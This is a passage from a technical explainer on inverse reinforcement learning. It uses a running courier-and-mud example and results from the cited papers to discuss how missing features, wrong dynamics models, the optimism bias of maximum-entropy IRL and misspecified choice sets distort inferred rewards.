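3. Score each candidate by how well its total over a trajectory predicts the logarithm of this probability, using a standard statistical test (the F-test).
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidates and learn their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height. Each learner had 100 or 200 demonstrations. The average true rewards were:

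| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random subset of candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Training on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features made a large difference only on CartPole. Although the full list there has just 14 features, using all of them gave a score of 115 out of 500, possibly because of noise and chance correlations. On the other two tasks, using every candidate feature worked about as well as selecting, although the learner's states were closer to the expert's with selected features.

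A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds products of three variables and estimates the probability of moving from one state to the next instead of treating states as independent. It compares the method with two adversarial methods, AIRL and GAIL, on four simulated walking and running robots. Adversarial methods train a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and derive a reward from that network.

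| | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |
| Selected features | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| State variables only | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,222 | 1,681 |
| AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| GAIL | 2,186 | 872 | 628 | −389 |

The selected rewards had between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 parameters in the neural networks. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 state variables, the method chose 12 features out of a possible 1,139. A person can read such a reward and edit it. Doubling the weight on forward speed raised HalfCheetah's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, although speeds varied widely within each group. (The Ant result doesn't show that the learner beat the expert, because both scores varied by nearly 1,000.)

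The selection step tests features one at a time, so two that always occur together get similar scores, even if the expert cares about only one. It can also select a feature that reflects necessity rather than preference. If every route crosses the same bridge, the bridge will be a common state whether or not the expert likes bridges. The later step that learns the weights can correct such a mistake, but only if the relevant features were selected.

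The follow-up also adds poor trajectories from a partly trained agent to the selection data. Training that agent required a reward, so a designer who doesn't know the reward would have to get poor trajectories some other way. Baimukashev and colleagues haven't tested the method on real robots or human demonstrations. They suggest that an encoder would have to compress images before the method could use them, which would bring back the problem of choosing an encoder.

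### The price of flexibility

When the designer already has good features, a more flexible reward can require more data than a simpler one. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process in otherwise similar algorithms. In a navigation task, the true reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits, and a grid of 25 bump-shaped features could approximate it well. Both versions found the correct policy, but the linear one needed fewer demonstrations. On a simulated robot arm, Levine and Koltun then replaced the grid with only the position of the arm's tip, and only the Gaussian process version could learn the reward. The designer could supply the reward's shape through the features or let the learner infer it from more data.

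A flexible reward also leaves more room for wrong explanations. Suppose the original courier's learner knows that a step costs 1, but it has no mud feature and instead gives each outcome of the short path its own reward, a for a dry trip and b for a slip. The long path is worth −2, and the courier takes it 88% of the time, so

0.8a + 0.2b = −4

The true values, a = 0 and b = −20, satisfy this equation. So do a = b = −4, but under these values the courier dislikes the short path and doesn't mind mud. The original features rule this out, because they give a dry trip along the short path no reward or penalty. A learner that inferred a = b = −4 would avoid the short path even after the mud dried.

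But a simple reward doesn't always transfer better. On GPIRL's highways, the linear methods did worse on new roads because they couldn't represent the rule about police cars. A reward is more likely to transfer when it is flexible enough to represent what the expert wants and the learning method discourages it from depending on anything else.

The neural networks' poor results on the walking robots are weaker evidence for the drawback of flexibility. Baimukashev and colleagues say that adversarial methods need a lot of data, but they didn't vary the number of demonstrations in their comparison, so it can't show how much more data the networks would have needed to catch up.

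### Choosing how flexible to be

Several of these methods choose the complexity of the reward automatically. The Indian buffet prior makes long lists of features improbable, and GPIRL penalises relevance weights. Jin and colleagues rely on the "Bayesian Occam's razor", which compares models by the probability they give the data, averaged over all the parameter values they allow. A flexible model can fit many different data sets, so it gives each one less probability.

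The courier's eggs show how this works. A simple model assumes one probability of taking the long path on all trips, and a flexible model allows a different probability when the courier carries eggs. Suppose every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, and the learner sees five trips of each kind:

| Trips on the long path | Simple model | Flexible model | Favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|
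| 4 of 5 with eggs, 1 of 5 without | 1/2,772 | 1/900 | Flexible, by 3.1 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 with eggs, 4 of 5 without | 1/495 | 1/900 | Simple, by 1.8 to 1 |

The middle columns give the average probability of the observed sequence of trips. In the second row, the flexible model can fit the data just as well as the simple one, but it scores lower because it also allows many patterns that didn't occur.

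This comparison depends on the model of the expert. If the courier's choices vary for a reason that Boltzmann choice doesn't include, such as habit or fatigue, the learner may add features to explain the variation, much as FIRL did with its expert's mistakes. The razor also can't distinguish between features that always occur together, because equally simple rewards built on either one get the same score.

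## Noticing a missing feature and getting it from people

A learner that keeps track of its own uncertainty can still fail to notice that it lacks a feature. Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability and updates it with each demonstration:

P(w | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | w) × P(w) / Σ P(demonstrations | w′) × P(w′)

The sum covers only the rewards that the learner's features can express, so the probabilities of those rewards always add up to 1. If all of them explain the demonstrations badly, dividing by the sum hides this, and the least bad one gets most of the probability.

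Without a mud feature, the courier's learner estimated a step weight of +0.40 from trips pooled across the fields with slip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, although the true weight is −1. After 1,000 such trips, a learner with a weak prior would have a posterior standard deviation of only about 0.03 around this wrong estimate. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out that methods like this compare hypotheses with one another without considering whether any of them is right.

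### Measuring how well the features explain a person

Their remedy is to infer the reward and the quality of its fit together. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, set out the general version. They model a person who chooses a trajectory x, with feature totals Φ(x), as follows:

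P(x | w, β) ∝ exp( β × w · Φ(x) )

The number β is the inverse temperature in Boltzmann choice, so β = 0 means random behaviour. Most IRL methods fix β in advance, but here the learner infers it. Doubling w has the same effect as doubling β, so Bobu and colleagues restrict w to length 1. The weights then give only the direction of the preference, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows it.

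For demonstrations, the method works like this:

1. List some candidate directions for w and some values of β. The experiments used 19 directions and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally probable at first.
2. For each combination, calculate how probable the demonstration is compared with 1,500 other trajectories that the robot could have followed.
3. Update the probability of each combination with Bayes' rule.
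4. Find the most probable β for each direction. If it is below a threshold for every direction, conclude that the features don't explain the demonstration.

When β is near zero, all directions of w give the demonstration nearly the same probability, so a demonstration that fits none of them barely changes the robot's beliefs about w. The robot can also stop and ask for clarification.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for movement efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop.

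| What people tried to do | Robot had the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid the person's body | No | Low β for all weights |
| Avoid the body, from a start where this could also mean avoiding the laptop | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some demonstrations |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right weights from all 12 |

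The method worked as intended in the first two tests. In the third, it attributed some demonstrations to the wrong feature with high confidence, much as the courier's learner interpreted a dislike of mud as a liking for walking.

### Learning less from a puzzling push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to respond almost at once, which leaves no time for the full calculation. The 2018 paper uses a shortcut based on effort. If someone wants to change a feature that the robot knows about, they should push in a direction that changes it efficiently. The estimate is

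β = k / ( 2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

Here u is the push, k is its number of dimensions, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount.

Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm away from their body and the arm happens to dip towards the table. If the robot's only feature concerns the table, most of the effort looks wasted, because a light push straight down would have produced the same dip. With k = 7, a push of squared size 10 gives β = 0.5 if the smallest equivalent push has squared size 3, but β = 7 if the smallest equivalent push has squared size 9.5.

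To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. β was significantly higher when the robot's list included that feature than when it didn't. Even when the feature was missing, the pushes noticeably changed the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it.

From these recordings, the method estimates how likely it is that the known features explain a new push. It then updates the weights by

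new w = w + α × p × (Φ(corrected trajectory) − Φ(planned trajectory))

where α is the step size and p is a number between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on this estimate. With p = 1, this is the ordinary update, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing.

In a separate study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. The researchers compared the new method with one that always used p = 1, and measured how far the features of the robot's trajectory were from those of the ideal one. When the feature was missing, the new method had a significantly smaller error (p-value 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods' errors did not detectably differ (p-value 0.9991).

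Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because ignoring corrections can't teach a robot to hold a cup upright if the robot has no feature for the cup's angle.

### A clumsy person or a missing feature?

A low β means the person's behaviour looks far from optimal under every reward the learner can express. Either a missing feature or a shaky hand can cause this, and the method can't reliably distinguish the two. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that it can't distinguish an inadequate set of features from a wrong model of how people choose.

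Suppose the learner's only feature is extra steps, and the courier minds slipping only when carrying eggs. Over all trips, this courier takes each path half the time, so the learner estimates β as 0. It would make the same estimate for a courier who chose a path by tossing a coin at the edge of the field. The learner could not distinguish the two couriers from any number of trips unless it also recorded which ones involved eggs.

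More demonstrations can help when the robot has the right feature but people demonstrate it imperfectly. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table over the whole trajectory, so the optimal movement was to drop straight to the table and stay there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, but the robot could infer the right weights from all 12 together. When the robot lacked a feature for the person's body, 12 demonstrations only strengthened the evidence for a low β.

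One set of weights can stand out after many demonstrations even when the person is not merely noisy. In the courier's pooled trips, a fondness for walking stands out clearly, with a β of 0.40, but it is wrong. Looking at each field separately works better here. A noisy courier who liked walking that much would take the long path on 69% of trips across either field, whereas the real courier takes it on 88% of trips across one and 50% across the other. Something that differs between the fields must be affecting the choice.

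No measure of fit can detect a missing feature when the available features explain the data perfectly, as they do on the courier's original field. Flexible rewards make such perfect fits more common. Bobu and colleagues warn that a large enough space of rewards may always contain one that explains a given demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no single reward explains them all. Switching to a neural network therefore makes a designer less likely to leave something out, but makes any omission harder to notice.

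The confusion matters little if the robot just ignores input it can't explain, since it shouldn't learn much from a clumsy push either. But if the robot responds by asking for a new feature, it may waste a clumsy person's time on a feature it already has.

### Showing the robot a feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) trigger such a request when β is low. With their method, FERL, the robot asks for "feature traces", in which a person guides it from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person would start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

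FERL then trains a neural network φ to turn the robot's raw measurements into a value for the feature. Each trace implies that earlier states have higher values than later ones. People's movements aren't perfectly steady, so the method treats each comparison as a noisy one:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) )

It also encourages all the traces to start at about the same value and to end at about the same value. Every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison, so ten traces of 39 states each give 7,410 comparisons, although these are far from independent.

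The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and adjusts the weight of whichever feature that push changed most, which should be the new one. The push matters because the robot's existing weights couldn't explain it. Suppose instead that the courier's learner had already inferred +1 per step on the original field, and someone then taught it a mud feature. Rerunning the usual loop on the same trips would change nothing, because weights of +1 and 0 already predict the courier's behaviour. The learner would need new evidence, such as trips across the field with less mud, where those weights predict the long path 88% of the time but the courier takes it only half the time.

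The researchers compared FERL with a maximum entropy method that learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. Both methods had two known features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward in all three tasks, regardless of the amount of data, and they improved with more traces. The other method's rewards did not consistently improve with more demonstrations, up to the ten tested, even though demonstrations contained more states on average than traces (61 versus 39).

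Twelve people who were new to FERL then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than an expert's, but much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those the maximum entropy method learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. (An expert supplied the corrections that set the weights in both FERL conditions, so the novices taught only the features.)

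These people had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who feels uneasy about a robot's movements may not know what the missing feature is, or how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. With FERL, the designer also still had to choose the inputs. The robot's raw state had 27 position measurements plus the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because of spurious correlations, so the researchers had to give each network only one kind.

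*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends FERL to a setting in which a person first teaches all the features, one at a time, and then demonstrates the whole task. Feature traces can't replace demonstrations or corrections, because they define a feature without indicating how much the person cares about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as purely supplementary feedback for this reason. However, they require less knowledge from the person than the greedy feature teaching of Haug and colleagues, in which the expert has to know the true weights.

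### Asking which behaviours are alike

A person who can't isolate a feature may still be able to judge whether two behaviours are similar. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the chosen pair closer together and the third further away. For a chosen pair A and B and an odd one out N, the loss includes

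max( d(A, B) − d(A, N) + margin, 0 )

and the same term with A and B swapped, where d is the squared distance between two lists. The learner then infers each person's reward from that person's preferences between trajectories, with the lists as features.

In simulations of a robot arm, each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. After 100 questions, the method did no better than a random, untrained network, but after 1,000 it predicted new preferences better than all the alternatives. The random network often beat networks that had learned their features from preference questions. The researchers suggest that learning features biased towards the wrong things can be worse than not training.

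The benefit was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about trajectories that differed in their distance from a table and a laptop. The resulting features were twice as predictive of the true ones as a random network's, and led to better predictions of preferences. They worked about as well for a person whose answers were not in the training data, so people could share the work of answering 1,000 questions.

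Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. The courier would have the same difficulty if trips A and B were equally muddy and trips B and N were equally long. To decide which pair is more alike, the courier would have to weigh mud against distance. The answers may therefore partly reflect how much a person cares about each feature, although the method relies on those answers to find features that suit everyone.

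### Asking a language model

People often find it easier to say what matters than to demonstrate it. Recent methods use language models to turn people's descriptions into features, or to guess the features from the task.

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used GPT-4 to choose which features a robot should see. They gave it a task, such as picking up something to drink water from, and asked which of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures were relevant. A program then hid everything else in the robot's camera image. The robot imitated actions without inferring a reward, but inverse reinforcement learning involves the same problem of choosing relevant features. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, the robot succeeded more often than robots that learned from unfiltered images. In a study with 18 people, checking GPT-4's selection took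 significantly less time than making one by hand, and robots trained on the unchecked selections performed about as well as those trained on the checked ones.

A filter like this depends on the description being complete. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) therefore looks for unstated preferences in the differences between people's behaviour. Hwang and colleagues, whose Masked IRL used a language model to mark the relevant parts of a scene, also used demonstrations to complete vague instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path and works out what they were avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The accuracy of the marks was as follows:

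| Instruction | Marked as relevant but irrelevant (share of marks) | Relevant but not marked (share of relevant inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 21% | 0% |
| Vague | 47% | 9% |
| Vague, then completed by the model | 30% | 12% |

If the language model marks an irrelevant input as relevant, the learner needs more demonstrations to rule it out. If the model fails to mark a relevant input, the missing-feature problem returns. Masked IRL's penalty reduces this second risk, because strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked inputs instead, the language model's mistakes did the most damage with larger numbers of demonstrations. The method's smaller need for data therefore depends on penalizing the use of unmarked inputs rather than deleting them.

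The language model can also propose features that nobody listed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduce a method called ALGAE, which repeats four steps:

1. Find the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Show GPT-4o this trajectory and the person's demonstration, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
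3. Have GPT-4o write code to calculate the feature, then fit the weights with maximum entropy IRL.
4. Stop if the new best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm with one missing feature at a time. The scores below come from scenes in which the relevant object had moved, on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best:

| Method | Laptop | Table | Cup angle | Human |
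|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o lists features, IRL fits weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o chooses features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IRL on the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Comparing trajectories helped most with the laptop. For the distance to the human, ALGAE did no better than letting GPT-4o write the whole reward. The difference for the table is within the margin of error, with only three random seeds. Without a demonstration, GPT-4o tended to list many irrelevant features. This got worse with a real robot in a cluttered room, where GPT-4o's rewards included the robot's position relative to every object.

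ALGAE's results probably overstate how well it would work for a designer who doesn't know the true features. In the simulations, Peng and colleagues used the true features in step 4 to measure whether two trajectories were close enough. In practice, a person could judge the robot's behaviour instead, or the robot could estimate β, with the difficulties described above.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) works without a feature list. A language model writes reward functions as Python code, based on recordings of expert and random behaviour. The method keeps the functions that best separate the expert's states from the others, then prompts the model to improve them using the states they score badly. It then trains a policy on the best function and adds the resulting behaviour to the examples of non-expert behaviour. This last step can expose a feature that fits the recordings but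 leads the robot to behave wrongly, as arm rotation speed did in the reaching task of Tien and colleagues.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the better of two GRACE versions scored 6,085. The adversarial method GAIL scored 3,871 with 10 demonstrations and 5,521 with 200. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 demonstrations, and GRACE scored 5,921. GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model for each task, so it replaces some of the demonstrations with computation.

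Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when the person's preferences match what the language model would predict. More capable models should make fewer careless mistakes, but they can't remove this limitation, because people sometimes want unusual things. Given a description of a courier and a muddy field, a language model will probably suggest mud as the missing feature. It is less likely to suggest that the courier enjoys the view from the long path, and if mud already explains the trips, they won't show that another feature is missing.

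## How a wrong model of the expert's dynamics distorts the reward

A learner with every relevant feature can still infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about the effects of the expert's actions. This mistake is a dynamics mismatch, meaning that the learner uses a different transition function from the one the expert acted under.

Suppose the courier's learner has a mud feature and already knows that each extra step costs 1, so it only has to infer D, the cost of a slip. The courier takes the long path on 88% of trips, so the long path must be worth 2 more than the short one. The long path is worth −2, which puts the short path at −4:

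(slip probability) × D = 4

The courier's choices determine this product but not its two factors. The designer supplies the slip probability, and D absorbs any error in it.

| Assumed slip probability | Inferred D | Choice when the dry path is 3 steps longer | Choice when the dry path is 10 steps longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | Dry path | Dry path |
| 0.1 | 40 | Dry path | Muddy path |
| 0.2 (true) | 20 | Dry path | Muddy path |
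| 0.4 | 10 | Muddy path | Muddy path |

The last two columns show what the learner would do on two new fields where the slip probability is 0.2 and the learner knows it. With D = 80, it expects to lose 16 units of reward on the muddy path, so it walks ten extra steps to avoid a true expected loss of 4 and ends up 6 units worse off per trip. The courier would make that detour about once in 400 trips. With D = 10, the learner makes the opposite mistake and won't walk even three extra steps to stay dry. Underestimating the slip probability distorts D more than overestimating it by the same amount, because D is 4 divided by the assumed probability. An estimate 0.15 too low raises D by 60, while one 0.2 too high lowers it by only 10.

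A learner that kept its wrong slip probability of 0.05 would choose correctly on both new fields, because 0.05 × 80 is still 4. The error in the reward cancels the error in the dynamics as long as the learner plans with the same wrong model. If someone then corrects the slip probability without inferring the reward again, the learner's behaviour gets worse.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) warned in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that a wrong transition model can make the inferred reward wrong. They knew of no earlier study of how robust IRL is to such errors.

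### Whether the demonstrations reveal the error

On the original field, all four values of D predict the courier's choices perfectly. A second field may expose the mistake. On the field with a true slip probability of 0.1, the courier takes each path half the time, so the product there is 2. A learner that assumes 0.05 on both fields needs D = 80 on the original field and D = 40 on the second, so no single cost fits both. But if the learner assumes half the true probability on each field, D = 40 fits both and the mistake stays hidden.

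The second field was also the remedy for not knowing the step weight, and that remedy is itself sensitive to the dynamics. If the learner has the first field right at 0.2 but believes the second has a slip probability of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the two equations become

2 × (step weight) − 0.2 × (mud weight) = 2

2 × (step weight) − 0.15 × (mud weight) = 0

and their only solution is −3 for a step and −40 for a slip. An error of 0.05 in one probability has doubled one weight and tripled the other. The solution depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which the learner takes to be 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The new weights predict the courier's choices on both fields exactly.

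The recorded slips are evidence that the learner's slip probability is wrong, which the courier's choices alone don't show. In 1,000 trips, the courier takes the short path about 119 times and slips about 24 times, whereas a slip probability of 0.05 implies about 6 slips. How the learner uses this evidence depends on how it compares features. If it compares the recorded slips with the slips its model predicts, it can match 24 slips only by supposing that the courier takes the short path on 48% of trips, which gives D ≈ 42 and the wrong prediction about the path. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, note that the expert's feature expectations are sure to be achievable if the learner computes both sides of the comparison with the transition model it was given. The learner then counts 6 slips for the courier instead of 24 and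 returns to D = 80, which makes the calculation consistent but discards the only evidence that the slip probability was wrong.

### Noise in the expert's own movements

A designer can describe the ground correctly and still get the dynamics wrong. Suppose the short path is firm, with mud beside it, and the courier slips into the mud one time in five because its footing is unsteady. A designer who assumes that every step lands where the courier aims will set the slip probability to 0.

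Now no value of D works, because 0 × D can't equal 4. The model predicts that the courier takes the long path on 12% of trips, however much it minds mud. If the designer lets the step weight vary as well, the learner infers +1 per extra step, as it did without a mud feature, and so mistakes the courier's caution about an unsteady step for a preference for detours. The features now include mud, but that can't explain the detours because nobody ever touches the mud in the learner's model.

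The mistake hurts a learner that is steadier than the expert. A sure-footed robot with the courier's true reward would take the short path. With a reward of +1 per step, it takes the long path and loses 2 units on every trip.

Human movement has noise of a particular kind: the stronger the command to the muscles, the more the result varies. A small example shows how this affects the inferred reward. A person has to move a hand a distance of 1 with a single push. A push of size u moves the hand by u on average, with a standard deviation of σu. The person minds the squared distance from the target and also minds effort, at a rate r. The expected cost of a push is

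(1 − u)² + σ²u² + ru²

and the best push is u = 1/(1 + σ² + r). An observer who ignores the noise expects a push of 1/(1 + r), so the effort cost that fits the observed push is r + σ². With σ = 0.3 and r = 0.01, the observer infers 0.10, ten times the true cost. The person pushed gently to be accurate, and the observer concludes that the person is lazy. Assuming a constant amount of noise would not help, since it adds the same cost to every push and leaves the best one unchanged.

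Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human*, measured this kind of error in a fuller model. Inverse optimal control is the control engineer's counterpart of IRL, with costs in place of rewards. They simulated a one-jointed arm reaching for a target. Its cost function had three unknown parameters: the cost of effort at each moment, the cost of remaining speed at the end, and the cost of remaining force at the end. They generated 100 reaches for each setting of these parameters, then searched for the costs that made the reaches most probable under each of three noise models.

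| Learner's model of the movement noise | Error in the inferred costs |
|---|---|
| Grows with the command, as in the simulation | 0.027 |
| Constant, set to the true average level | 0.702 |
| Leaves out the part that grows with the command | 1.766 |

The errors are root mean squares on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a typical estimate is off by about 3% with the right noise model, by a factor of 2 with the constant average, and by a factor of almost 6 with the growing part left out. The middle row gives the learner an advantage, because an experimenter would need the true costs to calculate the average noise level. The learner therefore has to know both how much noise there is and how it depends on what the expert does, because the expert takes that dependence into account when choosing a movement.

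These numbers come from simulated reaches, for which the researchers had set both the costs and the noise. Schultheis and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets, and the inferred costs produced movements that looked much like the real ones. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and similar movements are weak evidence about them. The monkey recordings contained only hand positions. When the researchers limited their simulated data to hand positions too, the errors in the inferred costs of final speed and force grew roughly five- to eightfold, while the positions predicted from those costs hardly changed.

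### When the method treats luck as a choice

A learner can also have the right transition function and use it wrongly. Because of a single step in its algorithm, the maximum entropy method of 2008 predicts that the courier takes the muddy path on 86% of trips, even though the method uses the correct slip probability of 0.2.

Ziebart and colleagues make an action's probability proportional to the total weight of the paths that begin with it, where a path's weight is the exponential of its reward times its transition probabilities. Their algorithm adds up these weights backwards from the end of the trip:

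Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), summed over the actions

Write Q for the logarithm of Z(s, a) and V for the logarithm of Z(s), and the first line becomes

Q(s, a) = R(s) + log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The causal entropy version of 2010 begins from a different requirement. It looks for the most random policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, but it measures the randomness of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. In the solution, the logarithm of an action's probability is, up to a constant, the expected reward still to come plus the expected randomness of later choices. Both are averages over what the world might do next, so the score of an action is

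Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) is still the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the actions. The two methods differ only in whether they average over outcomes before or after taking the exponential.

Consider an even gamble between +10 and −10. The formulas score it as

2008: log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 10 − log 2 ≈ 9.3

2010: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

If the alternative is a safe option worth 5, the older formula predicts that the expert gambles 98.7% of the time, and the newer one predicts 0.7%.

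The formulas agree when the dynamics are deterministic, because there is only one next state and log(exp(V)) is V. They also agree when every possible next state has the same value. Otherwise the 2008 score is always higher, and when the possible values are close together, the excess is about half their variance. An even gamble between +0.1 and −0.1 gets 0.005 instead of 0, and one between +1 and −1 gets 0.43. So, as a rough guide, the 2008 paper's approximation is reasonable only when the values of the possible outcomes differ by much less than 1, at temperature 1.

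Gleave and Toyer explained that the model lets an agent get a good outcome for a small penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), which derives the same formula in a different way, relates the size of the penalty to how far the agent departs from the true probabilities. In the gamble, the agent makes the coin land on +10 almost every time and incurs a penalty of log 2, or about 0.7. On the muddy field, it cuts the chance of a slip from 0.2 to about one in two billion.

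A learner that uses the 2008 formula therefore has nearly the same problem as one that assumes a slip probability of 0. However large D is, the score of the short path can't fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, but the courier's behaviour requires a score of −4. If the step weight can vary too, every reward that reproduces the 88% assigns more than 0.88 to each extra step. The learner then infers that the courier prefers to walk farther, even though the designer supplied the right features and dynamics.

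In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe the flaw as a bias in the reward. The agent behaves as if it were maximising its true reward plus the logarithm of the probability of each transition on its path. They call this one of the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum entropy IRL.

The approximation in the 2008 paper is only part of the problem. Before making it, Ziebart and colleagues wrote down a more exact distribution that took too much computation to use in general. It draws all the world's random outcomes first, then applies the exponential rule to the paths that are possible given that draw. The muddy field is small enough to work out by hand, and there the distribution describes a courier who knows before setting out whether it will slip. In 80% of draws the short path is dry, and the courier takes it 88% of the time. In the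 other 20% the courier would slip, and it almost never takes the short path. Across all draws, it takes the short path on 70% of trips, which is only slightly closer than 86% to the true rate of 12%.

Ziebart and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2010. They wrote that earlier entropy models assume all the information is available from the start, whereas a real agent learns the next state only after acting. They also proved that the causal version minimizes the worst-case prediction loss when states become known one at a time, a guarantee that the earlier approach lacks.

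Their helicopter experiment gives little evidence of how much the correction matters in practice, because they didn't run the 2008 method on the same data. They generated five imperfect attempts at hovering in a simulator with random disturbances, and the causal method learned a controller that did better than the demonstrations. They compared it with maximum-margin planning, which did badly because no optimal trajectory matched the demonstrated features under any cost function.

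The remedy in the 2018 tutorial is to hold the dynamics fixed while fitting the policy, which gives the same averaging formula as the causal method. The problem persists wherever researchers leave this step out. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for methods that treat planning as a problem of probability. (The 2008 formula would suit an expert who really believed in such luck, but that is a fact about the expert, and the learner needs evidence for it.)

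### A wrong list of options

The transition function also determines which options the expert has. Suppose a locked gate blocks another dry path across the field, only one step longer than the short one, but the learner's map shows the gate open. A courier that picks the best available path takes the long one, which has a penalty of 2. On the learner's map, the courier has passed up a dry path with a penalty of 1, and the obvious explanation is that the courier gets a reward for walking.

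Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong only about which options the shopper considered, not about the features or how people choose between options.

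They sorted such mistakes by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's real one, and by whether the best option on either list was open to the person. They left out cases where the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, because the robot can recognise those at once and fall back on a safe policy.

For each class of mistake, they ran 24 simulations on grids of 20 by 20 cells containing lava and a goal. The simulated person demonstrated the best route on the real list. The robot assumed the person made Boltzmann choices from the robot's own list, inferred the weights on lava and time spent, and then planned a route. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that learned from the same demonstration with the correct list, so it is negative when the wrong list happened to help.

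| Class | Robot's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

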